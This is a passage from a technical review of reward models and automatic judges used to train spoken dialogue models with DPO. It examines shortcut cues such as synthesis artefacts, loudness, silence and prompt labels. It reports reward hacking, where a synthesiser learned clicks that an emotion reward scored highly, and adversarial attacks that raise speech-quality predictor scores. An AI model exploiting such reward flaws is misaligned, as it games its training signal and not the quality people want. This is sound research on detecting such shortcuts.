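Lu and colleagues infer from two observations that SDiaReward scores "true contextual prosody", meaning how well the melody and rhythm of speech suit the conversation. The detector failed on CosyVoice 2 while SDiaReward did not, which suggests that SDiaReward uses something other than artefacts. SDiaReward also gave its highest scores for synthetic speech to FireRedTTS-2, which takes the earlier conversation into account, and lower scores to the two synthesisers that generate one turn at a time.

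The results show that SDiaReward learned more than the artefacts specific to SoulX-Podcast, because a model that recognised only those would have scored near 50% on the other three synthesisers. But SDiaReward could still have relied on artefacts that synthesisers share or on traits of the human recordings, and both shortcuts would carry over to new synthesisers.

### Traces that synthesisers share

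Synthesisers from different developers can leave similar traces because they have similar parts. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes neural vocoders, the components that generate the final waveform, as nearly universal in modern synthesis. SoulX-Podcast and CosyVoice 2 resemble each other even more closely. According to Xie and colleagues, SoulX-Podcast follows the design of the CosyVoice series, in which a language model predicts speech tokens, a method called flow matching turns them into acoustic features, and a vocoder produces the sound. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) describes the same combination of a language model and flow matching.

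CosyVoice 2 is therefore closely related to the synthesiser that SDiaReward learned to reject, and it is the only one on which the detector failed. *FireRedTTS-2* (2025) describes a less similar system, with its own tokeniser and 16 layers of codes for each frame. SDiaReward was least accurate on FireRedTTS-2, where the smaller SDiaReward model's accuracy fell to 72.7%. Reliance on shared traces would explain that drop just as well as good contextual prosody does. It doesn't easily explain why OpenAI's synthesiser was the easiest to reject, unless that synthesiser's traces are strong or its single-turn delivery made it easy to recognise.

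The scores also allow a rough check on the claim about context. SoulX-Podcast also adapts to the conversation, so a model that rewarded contextual prosody should score it above CosyVoice 2. The chosen side averaged about 0.32 and beat the rejected side by 0.77 in the random sample, which puts the rejected side near −0.45. *SDiaReward-7B*, MYJOKERML's page for the released model, gives an average margin of 1.17 on the benchmark, which would put the rejected side near −0.85. Both estimates are well below CosyVoice 2's −0.04.

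These estimates are imprecise because they combine averages from different samples and include some style pairs. They suggest that SDiaReward penalises the synthesiser it was trained against more than that synthesiser's handling of context would justify.

### Traits of the human recordings

The test changed only the synthetic side, so if SDiaReward had learned to recognise the human recordings by their background noise, the same cue would have worked against all three new synthesisers. Its perfect score on web recordings fits this explanation, since those recordings come from many rooms and microphones. The score also fits the conclusion of Lu and colleagues, because spontaneous speech differs more from synthesis in its rhythm.

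Lu and colleagues ran speech enhancement on the human recordings to reduce noise. This probably weakened the noise cue, but may have added a new one, because enhancement can leave traces. In *AUDDT*, Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) found that a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019, an older collection of real and fake speech, labelled 82% of enhanced real recordings as fake. They used different enhancement methods from Lu and colleagues, so the figure may not apply directly to the SDiaReward recordings.

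Enhancement could also explain why the detector scored below chance on CosyVoice 2. If its accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly, as for SDiaReward, it rated the human recording as more likely to be synthetic than the CosyVoice 2 version in 61.4% of the pairs. This could happen if the enhanced human speech had more of the traces the detector responds to than the synthetic speech did.

### Why the detector's failure proves little

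The detector was more accurate than SDiaReward on FireRedTTS-2, and it reached 89.9% accuracy on OpenAI's synthesiser. Artefacts alone were therefore enough to identify the synthetic side in most cases for two of the three synthesisers. The argument that SDiaReward must use something other than artefacts depends on the CosyVoice 2 results.

The detector was also a weak choice for ruling out artefacts. Gustking, in *wav2vec2-large-xlsr-deepfake-audio-classification*, reports 92.9% accuracy for it on ASVspoof 2019, but that dataset predates all three synthesisers by years, and a detector that learned the flaws of older synthetic speech can miss those of newer systems.

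Other detectors do find traces of synthesis in CosyVoice 2's speech. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on speech cloned with CosyVoice 2. The detectors' accuracy ranged from 43.2% to 73.5%, and eight of the nine scored above 50%. These traces are weaker than those of many other synthesisers, but none of the nine detectors had SDiaReward's advantage of training on pairs from a close relative of CosyVoice 2.

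### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A direct test of contextual prosody would move a human reply into a conversation where its tone doesn't fit. The recording conditions would stay the same, so a model that judges context should score the reply lower. Lu and colleagues' training didn't require the model to judge context. Every turn is human on the chosen side and synthetic on the rejected side, so the model can rank a pair without relating the last turn to the earlier ones.

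The experimenters could also test the model after adding the same room noise to both versions, passing both through the same enhancement and equalising their loudness and length. If accuracy on web recordings stayed near 100%, those cues would no longer plausibly explain it.

They could also pass the human recordings through a vocoder, which keeps the words and delivery but adds synthesis traces. In one collection of such speech, the detector that Zhu and colleagues tested labelled 98% of the clips as fake. If SDiaReward still ranked the processed human version above a fully synthetic one, that would be good evidence that its scores depend on delivery. If the processed version lost its advantage, the original preference probably depended on artefacts.

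SDiaReward gave FireRedTTS-2 higher scores than the other two synthesisers, but Lu and colleagues didn't ask people whether its delivery suited the conversations better. A listening test would help show whether it did.

### The risk in using it to train a dialogue model

Lu and colleagues warn that reward models trained on varied recordings may respond to the acoustics of particular sources, and that optimisation could exploit this sensitivity as a shortcut. They advise caution in using SDiaReward for training and say it shouldn't replace human judgement. They didn't train a dialogue model with it, and left DPO and GRPO to future work. The page for the released model nevertheless lists improving dialogue systems among its uses. It describes the sound criterion as "real human speech vs. synthetic TTS".

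Every reply from a dialogue model is synthetic, so a reward model that detects synthesis would score highest whichever reply sounded most like the human recordings in its training data. Among ten versions of "I'm sorry", that could be the warmest one, or one with a faint room hum. A dialogue model trained with DPO on these rankings could then learn to add the hum. The risk would be small if the samples hardly differed in traits like hum.

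Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSRM*, took a precaution against this problem when they built a reward model from DailyTalk conversations. They synthesised some of the good replies with the same synthesisers as the bad ones, so the model couldn't rank those pairs by whether a reply was human or synthetic. In the remaining DailyTalk pairs, the good reply was always the human recording. The model has to learn something else to rank the fully synthetic pairs, but training still rewards it for preferring a human recording whenever a pair includes one. To remove that incentive, a developer would also need pairs in which a synthetic reply that suits the conversation beats a human reply that doesn't.

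## What automatic judges reward and what listeners prefer

Automatic judges label many preference pairs, so a model trained on them with DPO can learn the judges' biases. Some judges are audio language models that choose the better of two clips, and others are smaller models that predict listeners' ratings, such as UTMOS.

### Louder, wordier and happier speech

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, September 2026) tested six judges by changing one feature of a clip at a time. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four models fine-tuned to assess speech, including UniSRM. One of the fine-tuned models can only score single clips, so the comparisons of pairs come from the other five judges, which received every pair in both orders.

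For loudness, Huo and colleagues set 80 synthesised sentences to the same level and made louder and quieter copies that were otherwise identical. For wording, they had one synthesiser read 149 sentences and a simpler version of each with the same meaning, all in one voice. For emotion, they used recordings of ten speakers each reading the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry tones, with the loudness equalised and the silence at the start and end removed. Fifteen listeners judged a sample of 60 pairs.

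The table shows how often the altered clip won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Comparison | Average of five judges | Range across judges | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dB louder against the original level | 0.578 | 0.541–0.616 | 0.612 |
| Richer against simpler wording | 0.707 | 0.570–0.846 | 0.547 |
| Happy against neutral | 0.531 | 0.470–0.598 | 0.407 |
| Sad against neutral | 0.403 | 0.328–0.555 | 0.217 |

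All five judges favoured the louder copy. When the copies differed by only 3 decibels, the preference was detectable only in Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.528, so the bias matters most when clips differ clearly in loudness.

The automatic judges preferred richer wording much more strongly than the listeners did, and clip length doesn't explain the judges' preference. When Huo and colleagues padded the simpler version with silence to match the richer one's length, the padded clip won 0.41 of the time against the unpadded one. Repeating the simpler sentence gave 0.46. The richer version still beat the padded one 0.70 of the time. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length barely changed its preference, from 0.701 to 0.695. A judge meant to assess only the sound can therefore pick the reply with richer wording, unless both replies have the same text.

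The emotion results suggest a risk in using these preferences to teach empathy. Judges and listeners both marked down sad speech, but they heard isolated sentences, with no conversation to make sadness appropriate. In one case, a fine-tuned judge mistook a speaker's sad delivery for poor synthesis, calling the human recording "flat and robotic" and giving it 2 out of 10, against 9 for the neutral one. A softly spoken "I'm sorry" could lose to a brighter reading in the same way. For happy speech, the judges leaned slightly towards the emotional clip and the listeners towards the neutral one. The listeners' preference rests on 15 pairs, and only one of two statistical checks supports it.

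Reading a judge's explanations is a poor way to find these biases. In the loudness test, UniSRM chose the louder copy more often, but its explanations never included words such as "loud" or "quiet". Scoring clips one at a time can also hide a bias. When Huo and colleagues added a second of silence to each end of a clip, UniSRM gave 86% of the clips the same score as before. In direct comparisons of the two versions, the padded version's win rate was only 0.069.

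### A bias that listeners share

Listeners favoured the louder copy even more than the judges did, but that doesn't make loudness worth rewarding. The two clips contain the same speech, and anyone who wants the louder one can turn up the volume. The preference also depends on hearing the two levels side by side. If a model learns to make all its replies 6 decibels louder, the user turns the volume down and gains nothing. The speech may also distort at its loudest moments.

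Checking a judge against people doesn't reveal a bias of this kind, since a judge that shares it will agree with them more often.

By the earlier formula for a one-sided buzz, a share of 0.578 gives a best DPO margin of 0.31 for a model that responds only to loudness. The real share can be higher because developers usually discard ties. If half of the comparisons were ties, the louder clip would win 66% of the rest, and the best margin would rise to 0.65. However, pairs seldom differ by a full 6 decibels, which lowers the share. *EmpDPO*'s speech became 5.7 decibels louder in one training run, though nobody has traced that drift to a judge.

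Huo and colleagues advise setting clips to equal loudness and trimming the silence at their edges before judging, unless the judge is meant to assess those features. The training clips need the same treatment. Otherwise, even if loudness no longer affects the labels, the chosen clips can still be louder on average for some other reason, and DPO can learn that difference. Equalising the level of a whole clip keeps the contrast between stressed and unstressed words.

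### How the question is put to the judge

The way a developer runs the comparison can also determine the judge's answer. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) played pairs of clips to six general audio models in both orders. A judge that picks whichever clip comes first both times has responded to position. The 60 pairs in the naturalness test should have been easy to judge, because listeners' ratings of the two clips in each pair differed by at least one point.

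| Judge | Chose the same position in both orders | Chose the clip that listeners rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 55% | 58% |
| GPT-Audio | 76% | 52% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 87% | 53% |
| Voxtral Small | 87% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 100% | 50% |

In this test, the two clips were joined into one recording with a tone between them. When GPT-Audio received the clips as separate inputs, the rate at which it repeated its choice of position fell from 76% to 42%, but it still chose the better clip only 49% of the time.

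If the order is random, a judge that chooses clips by their position adds noise to the labels. The result is worse if the developer's program always plays the conditioned clip before the unconditioned one. A judge that always chooses the first clip then labels every conditioned clip as preferred, and any artefact of the conditioning predicts the label perfectly.

Asking the judge about each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent answers removes this effect. For Gemini 3 Flash, this would leave 58% of the pairs. Based on the figures in the table, its choices in those pairs would match the listeners' about 83% of the time, compared with 69% when it hears each pair once. GPT-Audio would be left with a quarter of the pairs and about 58% agreement, so consistency isn't enough to make a weak judge useful.

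Text in the prompt had an even larger effect. Park and colleagues asked the judges to identify which of eight emotions an actor was expressing. From the audio alone, their accuracy ranged from 13% to 68%. When the prompt also contained a wrong answer attributed to an emotion classifier, the accuracy of five of the six judges fell to 10% or less, even though they were still given the recording. The judges mostly copied the label when they couldn't identify the answer from the audio. Four of them ignored wrong labels for the language being spoken, which they could identify almost perfectly from the recording.

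GPT-Audio repeated a wrong emotion label 45% of the time when the label came after the question, but 99% of the time when it came as a hint in the scoring instructions. Developers who check conditioned speech often include the intended style in the judge's prompt. Park and colleagues didn't test this, but a judge given the label "sad" may well rate a clip as sad when it isn't.

### Clips that are hard to tell apart

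Judges are least reliable on the kind of pairs that on-policy sampling produces. *REAL* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with listeners on two sets of Chinese speech. One set had 400 pairs with fairly obvious differences. The other had 207 pairs from four strong synthesisers and included only pairs where listeners had a clear majority preference.

| Judge | Agreement on obvious differences | Agreement on subtle differences |
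|---|---|---|
| SpeechJudge | 83.0% | 58.5% |
| UniSRM | 80.8% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| REAL-Judge | 84.4% | 65.4% |

Song and colleagues trained REAL-Judge to tie each verdict to particular moments in the audio, such as a misplaced pause. This raised its agreement on the subtle pairs from 54.0% to 65.4%, still far below its agreement on the obvious ones. Ten versions of one sentence from one model in one voice probably differ less than the outputs of four synthesisers do. When the judge can barely detect the intended difference, even a slight bias towards louder speech can decide many of the labels.

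Predictors of listeners' ratings have a different weakness: they can miss errors that people hear. In *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026), three linguists marked 860 synthesised utterances for ten kinds of error, including wrong stress, misplaced pauses and unsuitable emotion. The predictors responded mainly to properties of the audio signal. Audio language models were better at detecting errors within words, but what they detected depended on the prompt. Neither kind of model reliably caught the full range of errors the linguists heard, although many had been introduced deliberately and some were quite crude.

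Encoding and decoding speech with a codec can also change its predicted quality score. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) found average changes between −0.10 and +0.14, depending on the predictor. If only one side of a pair has been through the codec, this alone can affect which clip scores higher.

Alavi and Williamson then trained a small model to alter speech slightly so that its predicted score would rise. They counted an attempt as successful if the score rose by more than 0.3 points while at least one independent measure got worse. The attack succeeded on 90% of utterances with the predictor NISQA, 21% with SSL-MOS, 14% with DNSMOS and 6% with UTMOS. The changes were mild and there was no listening test, so the figures compare the predictors under one kind of attack and don't measure how bad the speech sounded. UTMOS had the lowest rate, but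 Alavi and Williamson cite *Attacking UTMOS* (2026) for attacks that severely damage clean speech without lowering its UTMOS score.

They also retrained SSL-MOS to prefer unaltered speech, which served as a small test of matched pairs. Later attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time when both sides of each pair had passed through the same codec, and 17.2% of the time when the preferred side had skipped it. This was a single exploratory run, but the result is what one would expect if the predictor had learned to recognise the codec instead of the harmful changes.

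### Training towards artefacts that score well

A biased judge does more harm when a model is trained to maximise the judge's score. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found this in *RRPO* when they trained CosyVoice2 to speak with more emotion. They started from DiffRO, a method in which a reward model recognises the emotion in the generated speech. The calculation is differentiable from end to end, so its gradients show how each speech token should change to raise the score. The synthesiser learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants, which the reward model scored as emotion.

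To prevent this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model on 10,000 recordings with emotion labels from people, and made it harder to exploit in three ways:

- Label smoothing stops it from becoming too certain. With five emotions, the correct one gets a target of 0.92 instead of 1, and each of the others gets 0.02.
- A form of mixup adds a stretch of one recording to another and blends their labels according to the length and energy of the added part. Small changes in sound should then cause only small changes in the score.
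- Adversarial training finds the small change to the model's internal representation that most increases its error, and trains it to give the right answer anyway.

Twenty Mandarin speakers rated the resulting speech from 1 to 5.

| Training of CosyVoice2 | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Imitation of emotional recordings | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Original emotion reward | 3.65 | 3.61 |
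| Regularised emotion reward | 3.78 | 3.81 |

With the original reward, the speech sounded more emotional but slightly less natural than after imitation. The drop in naturalness is within the margin of error, so the gap between the two rewards, 3.61 against 3.81, is better evidence of harm. The listening test compared only the complete recipes, so it doesn't show how much of that gap came from the three techniques and how much from fine-tuning the reward model on more human labels. All the training recordings came from one male speaker.

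DPO on a fixed set of pairs is less prone to this problem. It can favour clicks only if some sampled clips already contain more clicks than others and the judge ranks those clips higher. Repeating the sampling and labelling could make clicks more common with each round.

Training on a reward can also worsen qualities that the reward doesn't measure. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a Korean call-centre voice with a reward for being easy to transcribe and for producing probable tokens. Its character error rate fell from 2.90% to 2.20%, but its speech became nearly monotone. Its Elo rating, calculated from wins and losses, fell from 1150 to 754, a gap that means listeners would choose the original voice about nine times out of ten.

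Shin and colleagues then tried three rounds of DPO on the original voice, each with 200 pairs labelled by people. The human labels avoided the collapse into monotone speech. The ratings after each round were 1097, 1190 and 1064. The second-round model was the best in the test, but its lead over the original corresponds to a win rate of only about 56%, and 596 votes spread over many systems are too few to establish so small a difference.

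### The same words, read and heard

Using people as judges doesn't solve everything, because how a reply sounds affects what they think of its content. Broukhim and colleagues found that readers and listeners picked the same reply for only 53 of 100 prompts. Some disagreement is inevitable with about nine raters per reply, but a rough calculation based on the reliability of their ratings suggests that the two groups might have agreed on up to three quarters of the prompts if their underlying preferences had been the same. Agreement was higher when both groups had strong preferences.

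Conversational context explains part of the difference. Forty of the prompts made sense only with the preceding turn, and the winner changed between text and audio for 68% of these, compared with 35% of the prompts that stood alone. When explaining their choices, listeners wrote more often about the user and about help, while readers wrote more often about detail. Length also helped replies about 40% more in text than in audio.

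The listeners rated sound quality separately from content. When a listener's sound rating was one standard deviation higher, their content rating was 7.8 points higher on the 100-point scale. When listeners declared a winner, its content rating averaged 27.9 points above the loser's, so the association is large enough to change some close decisions. The influence may run both ways, since people who like an answer may also rate its sound higher.

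All the clips in the main experiment had the same voice, and the experimenters had replaced any clips with obvious faults. Sound quality would vary much more if the two replies came from different synthesisers. In a follow-up, Broukhim and colleagues switched from a Kokoro voice to a Qwen3-TTS voice, and listeners rated the sound 18.5 points lower. If a developer uses one of these voices for the chosen replies and the other for the rejected ones, even careful human ratings of content will partly reflect the voice.

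### Sounding human and being good to talk to

Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues tested whether people want to talk to the agent that sounds most human (*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, November 2026). They took 120 turns from calls in which actors had improvised as customer-service staff, and had six commercial systems synthesise the same words. Listeners heard the customer's turn and then two versions of the reply. Half were asked to choose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and the other half the one they would prefer to talk to.

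All the clips went through a simulated telephone line and had the same speech level, which removed many differences in recording quality. A developer would want to remove such differences from a preference pair too.

The two questions ranked the systems differently. The table gives the estimated chance that listeners would choose each system over an average one.

| System | More human | Preferred to talk to |
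|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

The change for ElevenLabs could be chance, but the other three changes were statistically significant. Cartesia was at or near the top on both questions and OpenAI was at the bottom, so the two judgements overlap. Faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses improved both ratings. Varied pitch made people more willing to talk to an agent without making it sound more human.

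In a second experiment, listeners compared each system with the actor's own recording. They found the system more human in 19% of trials but preferred to talk to it in 36%. They preferred to talk to Cartesia in 49% of trials, so they were about as willing to talk to it as to the actor.

UTMOS, UTMOSv2 and NISQA all scored the human actors below every synthetic system, although listeners found the actors the most human. Synthetic clips with higher UTMOS or UTMOSv2 scores tended to sound less human, and none of the three scores reliably predicted whom people wanted to talk to. A developer who ranked these clips with UTMOS would tend to put the human recordings on the rejected side, which is the opposite error from that of a reward model that always favours recordings.

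Eight voices from one system varied about three quarters as much as the six systems did. A pair with a different voice on each side therefore includes a preference between voices, even if the developer meant to compare something else.

Listeners' preferences also depend on the role an agent plays. Woszczyk, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Is Natural Always Appropriate?*, asked 150 people to rate five synthesisers for human-likeness and for how convincing they were in five roles. Human-likeness correlated positively with suitability as an actor (0.47), a spontaneous speaker (0.40) and a reader (0.38), but negatively with suitability as an AI assistant (−0.44). Listeners found Kokoro's steady speech convincing for an assistant but thought Kyutai's system, which has more of the roughness of casual talk, was too raw.

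The result for assistants is weaker evidence than it looks. People may find a human-sounding voice unconvincing as an AI just because it doesn't sound like one, but still enjoy talking to it. When Girard and colleagues asked about this directly, listeners preferred the human actor more often than not. The listeners in the study by Woszczyk and colleagues also rated isolated sentences, and they agreed with one another only weakly.

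### When sound quality belongs in the preference

Sound quality is a legitimate reason to prefer a reply if users of the finished model would hear the difference and care about it. This includes faults that the dialogue model produces, such as slurred words. It excludes flaws that users would never hear, such as a buzz that only an outside synthesiser makes or, in a telephone service, a flaw that the line would filter out.

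Even a legitimate preference about sound needs its own label, as in Arora and colleagues' separate audio-quality pairs. If a single label marks the better reply overall, a clear recording of bad advice can rank above good advice with a slight crackle.

Treating "sounds synthetic" as a stand-in for "worse reply" fixes the label before anyone has compared the replies. In the calls that Girard and colleagues studied, listeners preferred the actor in 64% of trials on average. If each label recorded one listener's choice, the best DPO margin for a model that recognised only the source would be 0.58. Labelling every actor's recording as chosen raises the share to 100%, which removes the upper limit on the margin. Listeners were evenly divided between the actor and Cartesia, so this labelling would teach a preference they didn't have. SDiaReward, which ranks the human version higher in 96.6% of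 its own benchmark pairs, would probably overstate listeners' preferences just as much on calls like these.

The actor and the synthesiser also said the same words in those trials, so training on such pairs would teach a model nothing about whether an answer is correct or helpful. If a developer wants the model to sound human, the recording is a much better choice for the preferred side, since listeners found it more human in 81% of trials. The developer should then describe the result as more human-sounding speech, and needs separate evidence to claim that people prefer talking to the model.

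## How to test whether a preference signal reflects content or synthesis quality

A preference signal is anything that ranks replies, such as the labels in a data set, an automatic judge, a reward model or a dialogue model after DPO. Within audio research, shortcuts have been studied longest in fake-speech detection. Detectors with very low error rates on standard benchmarks often did badly on new recordings. A developer can adapt that field's tests to preference pairs.

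### What fake-speech detection offers

In July 2026, Rubio and colleagues turned their distinction between synthesis traces, pipeline accidents and channel effects into a test. By their definition, a detector relies on a shortcut if a pipeline accident is associated with the real or fake label in the training data and the detector's internal representation varies with that accident even when the synthesis traces stay the same.

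They checked the first condition by measuring eleven acoustic properties of each clip. The amount of silence separated real from fake speech strongly in the ASVspoof 2019 benchmark, less in the 2021 edition, and hardly at all in the test set of ASVspoof 5, whose organisers had trimmed the silence.

The second condition requires an intervention. Editing a finished clip can hide the traces that synthesis left in the speech but can't undo them. Adding silence doesn't hide them, so a jump in errors afterwards suggests that the detector relied on a shortcut. The table shows how much several changes raised two detectors' error cost, as a multiple of the original cost. Rubio and colleagues applied each change to both real and fake clips.

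| Change to the test clips | Detector trained with added distortion | Detector trained with trimmed silence, room echo, noise and codecs |
|---|---|---|
| None (original cost) | 0.004 | 0.203 |
| Four seconds of silence at the start | +63.1 | −0.1 |
| Four seconds of silence at the end | +43.1 | −0.2 |
| Frequencies below 2 kHz removed | +33.0 | +8.0 |
| Moderate noise | +2.7 | +0.5 |
| Different peak level | +0.1 | −0.1 |

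Silence made the first detector fail but didn't affect the second. Removing the low frequencies hurt both, probably because it also removed real evidence of synthesis, so that result isn't evidence of a shortcut. Telephone codecs affected the two detectors about equally. When a change hurts every model to a similar degree, the cause is probably the change itself, but when it hurts only models trained on the suspect data, the cause is probably the data.

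The multiples exaggerate the contrast because the first detector's detection cost was tiny on unaltered clips. With silence at the start, the detection costs were about 0.26 for the first detector and 0.18 for the second. The second was more robust to this change, but its detection cost on unaltered clips was about fifty times higher.

The amount of silence also matters. The detectors take just over four seconds of audio. If Rubio and colleagues added the silence before cutting clips to that length, silence at the start, unlike silence at the end, would have pushed out nearly all the speech. The result for silence at the end is therefore better evidence. A developer testing preference pairs should add only as much silence as the pairs contain.

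A shortcut can also make a detector look better. Negroni and colleagues combined their five detectors of known synthesis flaws and got an error rate of 19.76%. Adding a sixth that received only the durations of silences lowered it to about 12%. On speech from one synthesiser, Tacotron 2 with the WaveRNN waveform generator, the five flaw detectors found almost no evidence of synthesis, but the silences alone favoured "fake" by nearly ten to one. The silences gave no such evidence for three other synthesisers, so a developer has to repeat the check for each one.

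Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained a simple classifier to tell real speech from fake using only the silence at the edges of ASVspoof 2019 clips. With one definition of silence, its error rate was 18.8% on that benchmark, where guessing gives 50%, and 49.2% on recordings of public figures collected from the internet. With a stricter definition, the rates were 23.4% and 58.4%, and the cue was reversed in the internet recordings. Real clips in the benchmark began with a median of 0.77 seconds of silence, compared with 0.05 seconds for fake ones. In the internet recordings, the medians were zero for real clips and 0.24 seconds for fake ones.

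### Where a speech model encodes the difference

In *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?*, Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues (2026) compared a speech recogniser's internal states for real and synthetic speech. The recogniser feeds the output of a speech encoder into Llama, a text language model with 28 layers. They gave it recorded customer-service calls and Qwen3-TTS versions of the same utterances. At each layer, they reduced the internal states to two dimensions and measured how much the real and synthetic speech overlapped, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

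| Change to the synthetic speech | Layer 3 | Layer 14 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Added noise | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Pitch raised by two semitones | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Only telephone frequencies kept | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Speed increased by a fifth | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

The difference between real and synthetic speech was clear in the first half of the recogniser's layers and had mostly faded by the last. The recogniser only has to output words, so it can discard information about how the speech sounds, but a dialogue model that outputs audio tokens may have to keep it.

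Labrak and colleagues conclude that changes to timing and pitch disrupt the separation most. Other measures of separation support the claim about timing, but the overlap figures in the table don't. By that measure, noise had the largest effect at both earlier layers and speed had little. Only the real calls came over a telephone line, so some of the difference between real and synthetic calls comes from the channel.

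Making real and synthetic speech harder to separate didn't reliably make the synthetic speech better training material. In a half-real, half-synthetic mix, raising the pitch lowered the word error rate from 9.38% to 9.15%, while increasing the speed raised it to 9.53%. If a developer's probe can separate chosen from rejected clips using a layer's activations, that layer contains information about the difference, but the model may not use it in training.

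Silence can also change which layers look informative. When Elabid and Arar trained classifiers on single layers of the speech model WavLM, trimming the silence raised the first layer's error from 3.15% to 15.97% and changed how the layers ranked. Padding short clips with zeros also altered WavLM's internal states, even in the part that contained speech. A developer should therefore trim the clips before probing and process them without padding.

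### Before training: withhold what the label should depend on

The easiest tests to run need only the preference pairs and a small classifier. Each withholds some of the input and measures how often the classifier can still pick the chosen reply. The developer should train the classifier on some conversations and test it on others, with no texts or speakers shared between the two sets. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error at chance accuracy (50%) is 1.6 percentage points, so even 55% accuracy would be a clear warning.

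The classifier should first receive the audio of both replies without the conversation. If the label reflects how well a reply suits the conversation, the classifier shouldn't do much better than chance. An accuracy of 90% would mean that some cue predicts the label regardless of what the user said. The cue could come from the synthesiser's artefacts or from a general preference for expressive speech, and this test doesn't distinguish them. If the label concerns something audible in the reply alone, such as slurred words, high accuracy is expected.

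An accuracy of 50% doesn't fully rule out a cue in the data, because the same cue can mark the chosen side in one kind of conversation and the rejected side in another. Repeating the test separately for each kind would reveal it.

A classifier trained on the preference pairs should take the dialogue model's own audio tokens as input, since DPO can learn only from those. An off-the-shelf fake-speech detector is a poor substitute. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) ran the detector AASIST on Qwen3-TTS clones of speakers in recorded meetings. With one of the two cloning methods, AASIST flagged 1% of the clones and 17% of the genuine recordings as fake. On air-traffic radio, it flagged 99% of the genuine recordings.

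Next, the developer can replace the audio with measurements of each clip's loudness, duration and silence at either end. If accuracy stays high, a simple cue is enough to tell the clips apart, and leaving out one measurement at a time shows which one matters. That cue may still be part of the delivery rather than an artefact, since sad speech tends to be slower. Low accuracy rules out only the features measured. If the full audio gives 90% and the measurements give 52%, the main cue is probably something else, such as a buzz or a difference in voice.

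The third test uses the transcripts and no audio. *WavLM*-style classifiers aren't needed here, since an ordinary text model can compare the two replies. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) recommends leaving the audio out entirely instead of replacing it with silence, because silent audio may affect the answer. What the result means depends on the label:

| The label concerns | Result that suggests a problem | Other possible explanation |
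|---|---|---|
| Delivery, with the same words on both sides | Anything but 50% | A recogniser made the transcripts, and one side is harder to understand |
| Delivery, with different words | High accuracy | Kind wording and a kind voice often go together |
| Content | Low accuracy | The text model is too weak to judge the content |

For content labels, the developer should run the test again without the conversation. Good accuracy without it would suggest that the responses contain a cue like the human wording in Slam's training pairs.

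The transcript score is also a better baseline than chance for testing whether a judge uses the sound. In *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025), three text-only models answered questions from two audio benchmarks without the recordings, and all three beat chance on both. An above-chance score from text alone shows that a judge with access to the audio could rely on the text, but doesn't prove that it does.

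### Swap the conversation

A developer can test a judge or reward model by changing one part of its input at a time. The most direct test of fit uses two conversations that call for opposite choices. Yang and colleagues wrote neutrally worded user turns for this purpose. In one, the user says "I just bumped into my ex" in a surprised or sad tone, and each tone calls for a different reply.

Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of reply $y$ in conversation $x$. Reply $y_1$ suits conversation $x_1$, and $y_2$ suits $x_2$. The effect of fit is

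$$F=\tfrac12\big[r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_1,y_2)+r(x_2,y_2)-r(x_2,y_1)\big]$$

If a clip scores higher in both conversations because it is louder or cleaner, that advantage cancels in $F$, as does any tendency to score one conversation higher than the other. A strong preference for the same clip in both conversations, with $F$ near zero, suggests a shortcut. A developer can test a DPO-trained model the same way, using $\beta\,\Delta(y)$ as the score, because the prompt term also cancels.

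An experiment on text shows why both swaps are necessary. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) kept each reply fixed and changed only a demographic attribute in the prompt. Replies generated for the "white" version of a prompt scored 0.331 higher with that version than with the "black" one. Replies generated for the "black" version scored only 0.153 higher with their own version. The average of the two, 0.242, is the bonus for matching the prompt. Each figure differs from that average by 0.089, which is a general preference for the "white" version. A one-way swap would have combined this preference with the matching bonus.

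$F$ can also be low because the judge failed to recognise the user's tone. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, synthesised the same user sentence in two tones and wrote a suitable reply for each. Given one tone and both replies, Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 55.2% of the time, or 65.3% when prompted to attend to emotion. When it had to match both tones to both replies, its scores were 84.3% and 91.0%.

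Two extra questions help locate the failure. In the first, the judge names the user's emotion. In the second, it is given the emotion in text and picks the better reply. When Gemini 3 Pro answered both correctly, it still failed the original task 26% of the time. People also found the task hard, with a median score of 63%, so a developer should have listeners check the items before blaming a judge. On longer conversations where the user became frustrated at different points, the median listener scored 90%, but no judge exceeded 54.5% when choosing a reply for one conversation at a time.

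Passing the swap test shows that context affects the score, but the score could still depend on a synthesis flaw that occurs in only one speaking style.

### Swap the synthesisers

For a signal about content, the developer should have two synthesisers each read the good and the bad reply, which gives four clips. The following mean scores are illustrative:

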